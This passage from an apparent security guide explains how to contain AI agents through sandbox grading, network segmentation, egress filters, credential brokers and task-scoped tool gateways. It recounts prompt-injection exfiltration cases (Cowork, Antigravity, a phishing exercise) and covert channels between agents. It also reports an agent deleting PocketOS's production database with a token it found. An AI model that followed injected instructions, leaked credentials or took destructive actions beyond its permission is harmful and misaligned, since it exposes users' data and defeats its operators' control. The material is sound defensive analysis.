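A buyer often can't tell which of these controls a product has. Simon Willison complains that makers of sandboxes rarely document them thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. One attempt at a common standard appeared in March 2026. Fahmy, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, grades a product from 0 to 4 on each of seven layers of defence. aliathiullah's copy of the scoring rules, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, gives the mechanisms that earn each grade:

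| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | A process with all its user's permissions |
| 1 | Cooperative: the code inside can ignore or get around the limit | A setting that asks programs to use a proxy |
| 2 | Software-enforced: the code can't get around the limit, but an operator can change it | An ordinary container |
| 3 | Kernel-enforced: nobody can weaken the limit during the session | A process under Seatbelt |
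| 4 | Structural: the thing to be protected doesn't exist inside the sandbox | A microVM, or a sandbox with no network device |

The scale doesn't distinguish well between the strongest designs. It has no entry for separate hardware, and it gives a 4 to both an ordinary microVM and a confidential virtual machine, whose encrypted memory even the hypervisor can't read. That encryption mainly protects the virtual machine from its host, whereas containing an agent means protecting the host.

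The table shows how the rules apply if the bug-fixing agent's temporary environment is a microVM. It also includes Fahmy's grades for Claude Code on a developer's computer.

| Layer | Bug-fixing agent | Reason for the grade | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | 4 | It has its own kernel; an ordinary container would get 2 | 3 |
| Resource limits | 4 | The microVM has a fixed amount of memory and processor time | Not covered |
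| Files | 4 | Each task starts with a fresh disk and no host folders | 3 |
| Network | 1 | The firewall doesn't cover MCP servers or the setup steps | 3 |
| Credentials | 4 | Its only key expires with the task; a company password that it could read would reduce this to 1 | 1 |
| Actions | Not covered | People approve its changes, and human approval doesn't count | 2 |
| Logs | 2 | The harness records every command | 2 |

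Some of these grades depend on details the example leaves open, such as when the key expires, but they still show why a strong virtual machine isn't enough. Under the taxonomy's rules, a product fully addresses data theft only if it scores at least 2 on each of files, network and credentials. The bug-fixing agent scores too low on network, and Claude Code scores too low on credentials.

Fahmy gives Claude Code a 3 for compute isolation, but that score is open to dispute. The scoring rules limit any boundary with an escape hatch to 1, and Anthropic itself describes a process that can run commands outside the sandbox. The 3 seems fair only where the settings prevent this.

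No product that Fahmy scored covers all seven layers well, so he suggests combining products and giving the combination the highest grade at each layer. This can overstate the protection. If one product guards the shell and another guards only MCP servers, the second product's higher grade at a layer doesn't mean the shell is better protected there.

Fahmy's page labels version 1.0 as pending community review and names no outside reviewer. He also has a commercial interest. Product Hunt's *George Fahmy* lists him as the founder of Stakpak, and his example of a good combination uses Stakpak's product Warden to fill another product's gaps. The most detailed outside comment is TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder. He likes the scale but notes that nearly all the grades come from documentation rather than hands-on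 testing. He would add measures of how quickly a person learns of a problem and what happens after containment fails.

The project supplies a program that tests a sandbox from inside, which should give better evidence than a vendor's documentation. However, the program can't detect monitoring that runs outside the sandbox, and it may misidentify some virtual machines as unprotected processes.

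## Dividing the network and controlling outgoing traffic

A sandbox that keeps an agent's code away from the host's kernel usually still has a network connection, which a third-party package running inside it can use as easily as the agent can. A company can limit the damage either could do by restricting which of its systems can connect to each other and by filtering outgoing internet traffic.

### From a flat network to rules for each workload

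On a flat network, every machine can open a connection to every other. Suppose the invoicing company runs 200 workloads, where a workload is a program or service together with the machine it runs on. All 39,800 ordered pairs in a graph of that size (200 × 199) can then connect, and an intruder who takes over one workload can try to attack the other 199. The traditional remedy is to divide the network into a few large zones, for example to keep development away from production. CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025) calls this macrosegmentation. If the company puts its workloads into twenty segments of ten and blocks all traffic between segments, the number of pairs falls to:

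20 × 10 × 9 = 1,800

The intruder can now try only nine other workloads. But all workloads need packages, so the company lets every segment contact the package mirror. If the mirror can also connect to every workload, perhaps to deliver updates, the two-way access adds only 400 pairs, 200 in each direction. Yet anyone who takes over the mirror can use it to get from any workload to any other, which restores all 39,800 pairs. Blocking the mirror's outgoing connections wouldn't help if the workloads run what they download from it. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face ran through a package service that many sandboxes shared.

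The company could instead run four mirrors that each serve five segments. Even if an intruder took over all four, only 4 × 50 × 49 = 9,800 pairs could connect. With a mirror for each segment, the number would stay at 1,800, but staff would have to maintain twenty mirrors. The separation would fail if one central server controlled all twenty and an intruder could reach it from any of them.

Microsegmentation gives a single workload, or a small group, its own rules. In CISA's example, a server in a data centre can contact only the servers it needs for its job. If each of 200 workloads needs three others, the rules permit just 600 pairs.

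Fewer pairs don't always mean a shorter reach, though. If each workload's three connections went to other workloads at random, the share *s* of the network that an intruder could reach by following chains of connections would roughly satisfy:

*s* = 1 − *e*^(−3*s*)

The solution is about 0.94, or 188 of the 200 workloads. So 600 scattered connections could give an intruder far more reach than 1,800 connections inside closed segments. The true figure should be lower because real connections cluster around applications. But the company still needs to check transitive reach on its graph as well as count its rules.

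The company also has to choose where to enforce the rules. CISA lists network devices, software on each machine, container systems, hypervisors and cloud services as options. Software on the machine can often tell which program is requesting a connection, but code that takes over the machine may switch that software off. A rule in the hypervisor or a separate firewall would still apply, which makes those better places to confine an agent. CISA advises organisations to work out how an adversary could bypass each control, and to monitor any bypass they can't block.

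CISA suggests moving one application or group of systems at a time to avoid breaking things. Staff identify what the group depends on, choose its rules, and may first run the rules in a permissive mode that reports violations but doesn't block them. This suits a payroll server better than an agent, whose connections change with its task. A trial may miss a site that the agent needs next month. It may also record a connection that shouldn't exist, so somebody has to review the results before turning them into rules.

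### Zero trust

Systems inside even a small segment may trust each other too readily. In *Zero Trust Architecture* (NIST SP 800-207), Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) call such an area an implicit trust zone and compare it to an airport boarding area, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint is trusted. They want the zone to be as small as possible.

They define zero trust as a collection of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions about each request "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". A zero trust architecture is an organisation's plan for applying these ideas. It has seven tenets, which in shortened form are:

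- All data sources and computing services count as resources.
- The organisation secures all communication, and a place on its own network earns no trust.
- Access lasts for one session, and access to one resource doesn't grant access to another.
- Policy takes account of changing facts, such as the requester's identity, the state of its device and its past behaviour.
- The organisation monitors the security of all its devices.
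- Authentication and authorisation come before access, and the checks continue during the session.
- The organisation collects data about its systems and traffic, and uses it to improve its policies.

When the bug-fixing agent requests a package, a gateway in front of the mirror, called the policy enforcement point, forwards the request to a policy decision point. There, a policy engine decides whether to grant access, and a policy administrator signals the gateway to open or refuse the connection. These signals travel over a control plane, separate from the network that carries the packages. The agent has to pass another check to reach the code repository.

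Some older systems can't work with a gateway of their own, so the organisation may place one gateway in front of a group of them. Rose and colleagues warn that this gateway may not protect each system individually, and may let users who pass it see systems they have no right to use.

Zero trust works poorly against prompt injection because an injected request comes from the right agent, in the right sandbox, with a valid key. A policy that considers past behaviour might catch an unusual request, but an agent's ordinary work varies widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Publishes New Zero Trust Implementation Guidelines* reports a warning that many organisations rely too heavily on network access controls and overlook how applications make their own access decisions. Zero trust also takes a lot of work. The US National Security Agency's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) sorts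 152 activities into five phases.

### A layout for an AI developer

A company that trains and sells its own models has more to separate than the invoicing company does. One workable layout has six segments: training, evaluation, weight storage, production, office systems, and a management network that controls the machines in the other five. Default deny applies between them, with these exceptions:

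| Who opens the connection | To | What the rule permits | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office systems | Training | Submitting jobs and reading results through the scheduler | Researchers need to run experiments, but few need to log in to the accelerators |
| Office systems | Evaluation | Starting tests and reading scores | Researchers need the results |
| Training | Weight storage | Reading a starting checkpoint and adding new ones | A job must save its work, but a faulty job shouldn't overwrite older checkpoints |
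| Evaluation | Weight storage | Reading the checkpoint under test | A test needs one model, not the whole collection |
| Production | Weight storage | Reading approved releases | Customers should get only models that have passed review |
| Customers | Production | Sending requests to the public API | This is the product |
| Management network | All other segments | Starting, stopping and configuring machines, and collecting logs | Staff need a way to repair or stop anything |

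The connections left out of the table matter as much as those in it. Production can't contact training or office systems, so an attacker who breaks in through the public API can't reach unreleased work directly. Weight storage doesn't initiate any connections. Training and evaluation have no route to the internet, and they get their packages from separate mirrors so that an attacker who compromises one mirror can't use it to move between them.

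The evaluation environment also needs to separate the servers that run the model from the sandboxes that carry out its tool calls, because testers let unfinished models act there. The servers must load the model's weights, but the sandboxes don't need access to them, and the harness can pass text between the two. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox then has no direct route to weight storage unless it can also take over the harness or a model server.

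CISA notes that a management network is often particularly trusted and should ideally have strict controls and monitoring. It can connect to everything, so it resembles the shared mirror in the pair-counting example, except that the other segments can't open connections to it. Administrators should enter it from dedicated computers, because if ordinary office laptops could reach it, an attacker could use any office email to try to get in.

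One-way rules don't protect the management network completely. Software there reads logs and status reports from machines that an attacker may control, and a flaw in that software could let the attacker in. Text in a log can also mislead an agent that helps administrators, and an agent inside the management network can reach the whole company. A safer design would have the agent read copies of the logs in another segment and propose commands for a person to run.

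Cloud products don't always support divisions this fine. AWS's *Network architecture* describes a platform for coding agents that lets each code repository have its own allowlist but merges these lists into one policy shared by all its agents. If 30 repositories each add a different site, an agent working on any of them can reach all 30. AWS also notes that hosted agents with identical network settings share network interfaces, so a rule attached to the interface can't treat those agents differently. A company that needs stricter separation may have to give sensitive projects their own networks.

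### What each egress filter can see

Some agents still need to contact the internet, and filters differ in how much of each connection they examine. A web request has a destination, a method such as GET (fetch) or POST (send), a path to a page or function there, and sometimes a body of data. TLS, the encryption on most web traffic, hides the method, path and body from ordinary firewalls.

| Filter | What it examines | What it can't see |
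|---|---|---|
| Address filter | The numerical internet address and port | Which of several sites at that address the program wants, or what it sends |
| Domain-name filter | The lookup that turns a site's name into an address | Connections that skip the lookup, or anything sent afterwards |
| TLS server-name filter | The site name that a program gives when it starts an encrypted connection | The method, path and body, or whether the name is true |
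| Decrypting proxy | The method and path, and the body if the company wants | Why the agent made the request, or any traffic that goes around the proxy |

Address filters are simple, but a large hosting company may serve thousands of sites from the same addresses and move a site to a new address without notice. The other filters use names, which are more stable and easier for people to review.

AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026) describes a server-name filter for agents that browse the web or run code. The agents have no public address, and all their traffic must pass through a firewall that permits only listed domains. AWS warns that a program could get past this filter by manipulating the server name it gives. It recommends adding a filter on domain-name lookups, which can also block attempts to smuggle data out through them. It also suggests address rules for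 important blocked destinations.

The server-name filter has to let a connection begin before it can read the name, so a blocked server may detect the attempted connection even though it receives no request. If one AWS firewall serves several networks, its domain rules apply by default only to the network where it is installed, until an administrator adds the others.

A decrypting proxy reveals the most about outgoing traffic because it sits in the middle of the encrypted connection. The sandbox must accept the proxy's certificate as proof of identity, and some programs reject it. The proxy can also read every password and file that passes through it, which makes it a valuable target. Allowing only GET requests doesn't stop every leak, because the requested path can contain information.

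A permitted domain name can cover more than a reviewer expects. *Agentic Workflow Firewall*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, describes a filter that allows every subdomain of a permitted domain except those the user blocks. The filter can also filter by path if the user turns on decryption, and it logs allowed and blocked traffic. A company can use those logs to find and remove allowlist entries that agents never use.

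Operators must also decide whether a filter that stops working should block all traffic (fail closed) or let it through unchecked (fail open). Agents may lose hours of work if the filter fails closed. The AWS platform for coding agents keeps sessions running through an outage of its domain-name filter, because a session can last up to eight hours. For a sandbox with customer records, losing the session would usually be better than leaving its traffic unchecked.

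### A policy for the coding agent

The bug-fixing agent's sandbox needs two destinations, the code repository and the package mirror. The harness runs outside the sandbox here and handles requests to the model and the ticket server. A default-deny policy for the sandbox could look like this:

```
Default: deny, and log the attempt

Rule 1   Program:      git
         Destination:  code repository server, port 443
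         Requests:     GET and POST, under /invoicing/ only

Rule 2   Program:      package installer
         Destination:  package mirror, port 443
         Requests:     GET only, under /approved/

Expires: when the task ends
```

Git, the program that copies code to and from the repository, uses POST for uploads and some downloads, so Rule 1 has to permit it. Git also puts the branch name in the request's body, so a rule about methods and paths can't limit the agent to one branch. The repository server has to enforce that limit by checking the agent's key.

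Rule 2 is stricter because the installer only needs to fetch files. The rule works best if the mirror serves only stored copies. A mirror that forwards unfamiliar package names to a public registry would send some of the agent's text to the internet, even though the sandbox has no internet route.

NVIDIA's sandbox software supports such policies. NVIDIA's *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy* gives an example that lets one program read from GitHub's API and denies everything else. The proxy decrypts each request to check its HTTP method. NVIDIA's *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent from making arbitrary outbound* (2026) explains that NemoClaw identifies the program by its location and a fingerprint of its file, so another program can't qualify just by taking the same name. But a malicious package can often start the genuine git program, and the filter can't distinguish the resulting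 requests from ones the agent asked for.

NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox lets me restrict an AI agent to only git* (2026) offers a policy that lists GitHub's servers and the programs that may contact them, but no methods or paths. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the proxy doesn't inspect the contents of a connection unless the policy declares a protocol for it. This policy would therefore stop the agent from contacting an unknown server, but if the agent had a key that worked for a stranger's GitHub repository, it could still send the company's code there.

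### The Cowork leak

Anthropic's Cowork had a similar weakness. Its virtual machine could contact only a short list of outside domains, including Anthropic's API, which Cowork needs to work. In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release as a research preview, a security company showed that files could leave through that domain.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a demonstration in which a user gives Cowork a folder of property records and then a document from the internet. The document contains hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude follows the instructions and uploads a loan estimate to that account without Cowork asking the user for approval. Willison (2026), in a piece of the same title, called this use of an approved domain a "creative workaround".

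The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5, which resists injections better, leaked customer records by the same route. These were researchers' tests, and neither PromptArmor nor Anthropic reports a theft from a real user. PromptArmor says that the researcher Johann Rehberger had already found the flaw in Claude's chat service, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

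None of the four filters would necessarily have stopped the upload. The address and names were correct. A rule about methods and paths would have helped only if Cowork never needed to upload files through the same function. The only clear sign of trouble was that the key belonged to somebody else.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that decrypts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests with the token that Cowork issued for that session. The proxy also blocks settings that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. It runs inside the virtual machine because a request from Cowork looks like any other customer's request by the time it reaches Anthropic's servers. However, code with full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy.

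The leak led Anthropic to treat each allowlist entry as a capability grant, covering every function at an address, rather than as a safe destination. For example, the AWS guide's sample allowlist contains AWS's general domain, which agents may need for AWS services, but the guide warns that this entry also covers public storage and programs that other AWS customers run. It recommends private connections to the AWS services instead, so that the allowlist can name only the outside domains the agent needs.

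A useful test for any entry is whether a stranger could open an account there and receive data through it. A stranger could do this on code-hosting sites, cloud storage and many model APIs. A company can still permit these services, but it needs a rule about accounts or keys as well as destinations.

Anthropic points out that the hypervisor and other established components held, while a proxy it had written itself failed. That is a reason to prefer widely used filters, but a widely used filter with the same list would also have let the upload through, because the mistake was in what the list permitted.

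### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described the underlying problem long before there were AI agents. A customer who runs somebody else's program on private data can stop it from reading other files, but the program might still send the private data to the program's owner. The confinement problem is how to prevent this for any program.

Lampson sorts the possible leaks into three categories. A storage channel is something that the confined program can change and an outside program can examine, such as a shared file. A legitimate channel is an output that the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services, which could have a message encoded in the amount. A covert channel is something nobody intended for communication, such as how heavily the program loads the computer. (Later writers often count storage channels as covert too.)

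The storage doesn't have to hold readable text. In one of Lampson's examples, two programs share a file, and the system prevents one from writing while the other is reading. The confined program can only read the file, but by opening and closing it at chosen moments, it controls whether the file is available to the other program. This conveys one bit, and the programs can repeat it to send a message of any length.

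Two agents in separate sandboxes can exchange messages through any storage that one can change and the other can observe, such as a ticket system, a package cache or a folder for test results. Blocking direct connections between the sandboxes doesn't close this route. A company that wants two agents to work independently, for example because one reviews the other's code, has to look for shared storage as well as network routes.

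Lampson's simplest solution is total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program. He dismisses this as impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information. He instead proposes a transitivity rule, under which any untrusted program that a confined program calls must also be confined. Under this rule, the company must either secure the package mirror well enough to trust it or restrict the mirror's connections as tightly as the agent's.

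Storage channels are usually easier to close than covert ones. The company can give each sandbox its own copy of a file, much as Lampson suggests, so that changes in one sandbox don't appear in another. Lipner, replying to Lampson in 1975, thought that closing the covert channel would slow a system down unreasonably (quoted in Portland State University lecture slides, 2007).

An easier option, which Lampson also mentions, is to accept the channel but limit its capacity. How much this helps depends on what the company is protecting. Through a channel that carries 10 bits a second, 1 terabyte of model weights would take about 25,000 years to leak, while a 40-character password, at 8 bits per character, would take 32 seconds. Limiting the volume of outgoing traffic can therefore protect weights reasonably well, but the best protection for a password is to keep it out of the sandbox.

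### Agents that need the web

Strict egress rules barely hinder the bug-fixing agent because it needs only two destinations. They hinder an agent that compares suppliers or reviews recent research much more, since nobody can list the useful sites beforehand. Even permitted sites may not load properly because, as AWS notes, pages often depend on files from other domains, including content delivery networks that serve many companies, so the allowlist has to grow. AWS also acknowledges that agents' need for outside tools complicates allowlist design, and advises companies to permit specific endpoints instead of broad categories.

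If the rules for outgoing traffic are too strict, the agent may give a poor answer because it couldn't read the best source, and the user may not notice. Employees may also move the work to a personal account where no rules apply. If the rules are too loose, one misleading page may be enough to cause a leak. How strict they should be depends on what else the agent can access. An agent with customers' records can leak much more than one in an empty sandbox. But even the agent in an empty sandbox needs some limits, because it can attack other people's systems if its outgoing traffic is unrestricted.

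The company can sometimes avoid giving agents live web access. With a cached copy of a programming manual, an agent can look things up without sending anything to the internet, and each lookup returns the same result every time, which is useful for evaluations. But someone has to choose what to copy and keep it up to date. An agent that relies on last year's copy may recommend an old version of a package, with a flaw that its developers have since fixed.

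Read-only mirrors are better for material that changes often, because the company can update them on a schedule. Agents must not be able to write to a mirror, or it becomes a storage channel. Staff can scan new packages before the mirror accepts them. However, a research agent might need more pages than any mirror could hold.

With brokered requests, the agent asks a service outside its sandbox to search the web and return the results. The agent has no internet route and can't upload a file to an arbitrary site. AWS sells such a service, and AWS's *Domain and publish date filters for Web Search on AgentCore* calls the service's design "zero-egress" because search queries stay within AWS. The queries still leave the agent's sandbox, so a query that contains a customer's name gives that name to AWS.

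Agents have been able to limit each search to chosen domains or dates since August 2026, according to AWS's *Web Search in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds domain and published date filtering* (2026). These filters can improve the results, but they aren't a security boundary, because an agent following an injected instruction could choose different ones. Only a limit that the administrator sets and the agent can't change would work as a boundary.

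Brokered results can still contain injected instructions. To limit the harm, a company can split the work between two agents. One reads the web but has no secrets and no route to internal systems, and the other has internal access but never sees a web page. Anthropic notes that sub-agents can isolate untrusted content by returning structured facts instead of raw text, but warns that the main agent may trust a sub-agent's answer more than the page itself. If the harness rejects everything from the first agent except a price and a delivery date, an injected instruction is unlikely to get through, though a false price still could. A free-text summary could carry an instruction almost as easily as the original page.

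## Separating tools, identities and credentials

Egress rules limit which systems an agent can contact, but an agent can still do harm at a permitted address. Suppose the invoicing company sets up an agent to answer customers' emails. Its sandbox allows connections to the mail server so that the agent can send replies. The agent could use the same connection to email the whole customer list to a stranger. A filter that decrypts the traffic could inspect both kinds of message, but it couldn't identify the legitimate ones without data on which customer the agent was helping. The company therefore also has to limit what the agent's tools can do and whose authority the agent uses when it calls them.

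### Own and borrowed identities

An agent with its own identity has an account or key that belongs to it alone. An agent with a borrowed identity uses the account of the person it works for, so other systems can't tell its actions from that person's. Borrowing is easier to set up, because an agent on an employee's laptop can use whatever sessions are already open there.

Running an agent under an employee's account also lets strangers use the employee's authority. Suppose a support worker can read the records of all 40,000 customers, and an email agent runs under the worker's account. A stranger can't read those records but can send the worker an email with hidden instructions. If the agent follows them, it looks up the records with the worker's permissions, and the database accepts the request because it comes from an authorised account. Security specialists call such an agent a confused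 deputy, because it has authority that the author of the instructions lacks.

Giving the agent its own account doesn't solve this if the account is too powerful. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an agent that helps developers across a company and can read all of its code. An employee who can't open a certain repository can ask the agent to fetch the contents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file on the company's devices. When someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, the agent deletes the logs.

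A safer system permits an action only if the user, the agent and the task all permit it. If *U* is the set of actions open to the user, *A* the set open to the agent, and *T* the set that the task needs, the agent may do only what is in all three:

*U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

In the support worker's case, *U* includes reading and changing 40,000 records, *A* includes reading them but not changing them, and *T* includes reading one customer's record. Checking *U* stops an employee from using the agent to open somebody else's repository. It doesn't protect against the stranger's email, because the worker and the agent are both allowed to read every record. Only checking *T* prevents the agent from looking up the other 39,999 records.

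"On-behalf-of" tokens are one way to enforce *U*, because they pass on a user's authority without exceeding it. Goel notes that they also preserve a record of who was responsible, but they need extra infrastructure and can get in the way of work if their scope is too narrow. They don't suit an agent that runs with no user present, such as one that sorts invoices overnight, which needs its own permissions.

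A separate identity also makes an agent easier to stop. In Cowork, Anthropic gives the virtual machine a single-session token with reduced permissions, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own access. Anthropic hasn't settled whether agents in general should have their own identities or inherit their users', and suspects the answer is a mix of the two. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, by contrast, want every agent to have a distinct identity with its own cryptographic keys, because attackers can steal keys that are static, shared or poorly protected. A shared credential was also involved in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face.

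### A brokered tool call, step by step

Enforcing *T* requires a program that can identify the task. A tool gateway is a program outside the sandbox that receives the agent's tool requests and carries out only the permitted ones. A tool gateway that also supplies the credentials is a credential broker. Suppose a customer opens ticket 5127 to complain that the company charged her twice, and the email agent needs to see invoice 9042.

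1. The agent asks. The model writes a request that names the "read invoice" tool and the invoice number. The harness sends it to the gateway with a session token that works nowhere else.
2. The gateway checks identity. It uses the token to look up which agent is asking, for which employee and on which ticket. The harness recorded these facts when the work began, so nothing the model writes can change them.
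3. The gateway checks the task. Billing tickets permit reading invoices and replying to the customer, but not deleting anything.
4. The gateway checks the arguments. Invoice 9042 has to belong to the customer who opened ticket 5127.
5. The gateway checks the destination. It takes the invoice system's address from its own settings, so the agent can't redirect the request to another server.
6. The gateway adds a credential. It obtains a key that can read this customer's invoices for two minutes, and attaches it to the request. The key never enters the sandbox or the model's prompt.
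7. The gateway returns and logs the result. It removes anything that looks like a secret, passes the invoice to the agent, and records the request, the decision and the outcome in a log that the agent can't change.

Other requests on the same ticket would go differently:

| Request | What the gateway finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoice 9043 | It belongs to another customer | Refused |
| Delete invoice 9042 | Billing tickets don't permit deletion | Refused |
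| Email invoice 9042 to a new address | The address isn't on the customer's record | Refused |
| Refund the second payment | Refunds need a person's approval | Waits for a member of staff |

Hiding the key isn't enough. Without step 4, an injected instruction could still make the agent read all 40,000 customers' invoices one at a time, and the gateway would supply a fresh key for each.

The gateway also has to repeat its checks for every request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a company that checks its support agent's permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component that the agent uses, and the agent still relies on the start-up decisions when it calls sensitive account functions. Repeating the checks needn't add much time. If each takes 50 milliseconds, a task with 300 tool calls takes 15 seconds longer.

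A request that looks harmless can have powerful effects. In Goel's example, a sandboxed agent is allowed to trigger a company's automated build and release jobs, which run outside the sandbox with production credentials that the agent doesn't have. If the agent can also write the scripts those jobs run, it can use those credentials by starting a job. The gateway's rules therefore have to cover what a tool can reach through other systems, as well as the tool's name.

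Tool results also need checking, because they may contain injected instructions. In Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic routes tool calls through proxies that enforce file and network rules and can inspect results before the model reads them. A small, fast model can do this inspection. Anthropic accepts the added delay because logs are little help after an attack. If injected instructions lead an agent to leak data, the log shows only a successful call by an authorised agent.

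Anyone who took over the gateway could use every credential it can obtain. A company can limit this risk by running separate gateways for its most valuable systems. The company also has to write some of the checks itself, because no supplier knows which invoices belong to which ticket. These checks are a risk too, because in Anthropic's experience home-made components fail first.

### Local and remote MCP servers

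In the brokered design, an MCP server belongs between the gateway and the invoice system. MCP standardises how a harness calls a tool, but the company still has to decide which calls a ticket permits. If the harness can contact the server directly, it can bypass all of the gateway's checks.

A local MCP server runs on the user's own computer. According to Anthropic, a company using one can read its code and pin its version so that it doesn't change unexpectedly, but the server may have all the user's access to that computer. A remote server runs on somebody else's machines. It can't open the user's files by itself, but its operator can change what it does at any time after the company has approved it. Anthropic keeps reviewing the remote servers in its own directory and advises companies to treat all others as untrusted and test them first on fake data.

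Auditing a server doesn't make its results safe. A well-written GitHub connector will still return a project description that an attacker wrote. The server's descriptions of its tools are another source of instructions, because the model reads them to learn how to use the tools. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that models more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and that attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to legitimate ones. They recommend a standard, neutral format for descriptions and an allowlist of approved tools and versions. For a remote server, a gateway could compare each description with the approved one and stop if it has changed, but it couldn't detect a change in a tool's behaviour if the description stayed the same.

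Credentials also need more care with remote servers, because the server's operator receives any key the gateway attaches to a request. A key that expires after two minutes and covers only one customer's invoices limits what a dishonest operator could take.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three powers in one agent:

- access to private data
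- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out

To steal data by prompt injection, an attacker needs an agent that reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can communicate externally. The attacker places instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent follows them and sends the private data out. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this theft. Meta published a similar rule in 2025, the "Agents Rule of Two", under which an agent should have no more than two of three such capabilities.

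Moving a capability to a sub-agent doesn't isolate it if the main agent can direct the sub-agent freely. Willison describes an attack that PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. A poisoned web page led the model to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and then send them out through a sub-agent that controlled a browser.

The rule addresses only theft, so an agent that satisfies it can still cause damage. For example, an agent that has access to private data but no contact with outside parties may delete the data by mistake.

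### Splitting the email agent

The invoicing company's email agent has all three powers. Its inbox contains private messages, anyone can write to it, and it sends replies. As with web research, the company could divide the work between two agents:

| | Reading agent | Replying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the customer's email | Yes | No |
| Can look up customers' records | No | Yes, one customer at a time |
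| Can send email | No | Yes, to the address on that customer's record |
| Produces | A form with fixed fields | A reply |

The form has one field for the type of request, chosen from a list of six, and one for an invoice number of up to five digits. The harness rejects anything else. It looks up the customer's record by the sender's address, without involving either model. An attacker gains little by forging that address, because the reply goes to the real customer.

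An email with injected instructions may still fool the reading agent. But the form can take only 6 × 100,000 different values, so it carries at most log₂(600,000) ≈ 19 bits, which is less than three characters of ordinary text and too little to pass the instructions on. The attacker can make the reading agent choose the wrong request type or invoice number, although the gateway will refuse an invoice number that belongs to somebody else.

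The reading agent should also start each email with an empty memory. Anthropic warns that an injection saved in an agent's memory returns every time the agent starts, so one malicious email could otherwise affect how the agent reads later ones.

The split makes the replies worse. Suppose a widow writes that the company charged her late husband's card twice, and asks to have his account put in her name. The reading agent enters "duplicate charge, invoice 9042" in the form, and the replying agent sends a cheerful explanation of refunds addressed to her husband. A free-text field would let the reading agent explain the situation, but it would also let an injected instruction through.

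One of the six types could be "other", for emails that go to a person. If a fifth of 400 daily emails fall into it, staff have to answer 80. The company could instead keep a single agent that drafts replies for people to send, but then someone has to read all 400 drafts carefully.

### What agents did with the credentials they could reach

Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026 shows the danger of letting an agent use an employee's identity. Claude Code could send out the employee's cloud credentials because they were in a file on the employee's computer. It leaked them in 24 of 25 runs. Every run used the same prompt, so the result shows that this prompt worked reliably but does not measure how often employees fall for such emails. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. A broker would have kept the credentials out of Claude's reach, but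 the rule against combining three powers would have helped only if the company treated text that a user pastes in as untrusted.

Discussing the attack created another risk. Staff shared the prompt in Slack, the company's chat service, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. They added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

A coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, without any attacker being involved. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, did this on 24 April with one call to the cloud provider Railway. The details come from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. By his account, reported in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a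 copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume.

Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that the agent got its authority from a token it found, which Crane had created to add and remove web domains. He says Railway didn't warn him that the token could also delete production data. Railway asked for no confirmation before deleting the data, and it kept the backups in the same volume. At first the newest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old, but Crane later confirmed that the company had its data back.

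The written safety rules PocketOS had given the agent didn't prevent the deletion. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. This list, which the press called a confession, is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model produced it afterward in answer to a question. A token that worked only for domains, or a gateway that refused deletions, would have stopped the agent. An inventory might not have helped, because Crane would presumably have recorded the token's purpose as managing domains, which was true but left out its most dangerous power. A credential's inventory entry should therefore list what the provider lets the credential do, preferably confirmed by a test.

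Professional testers have found similar excesses in commercial products. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report two authorised attacks they carried out in 2025. One targeted an assistant that diagnoses and fixes bugs reported on GitHub. Someone who could only file bug reports could get the assistant to run commands on its host servers once a repository's owner had asked it to look at the report. From those servers, the testers could reach cloud storage with copies of other repositories. The developers had assumed that an owner who requested a review consented to everything the assistant then did. Their monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

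The other product let users build their own agents and tools. It ran their code in containers with unrestricted outgoing traffic, and the testers found internal certificates and data from earlier sessions in those containers. Two products can't show how common such flaws are, and the vendors may have fixed these since. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that giving an agent a fixed role isn't enough, because untrusted text influences what it does. They recommend deciding whether to allow each tool call based on attributes such as the user's identity, the repository's owner and the sensitivity of the data. Such a rule would have limited the assistant to the repository with the bug.

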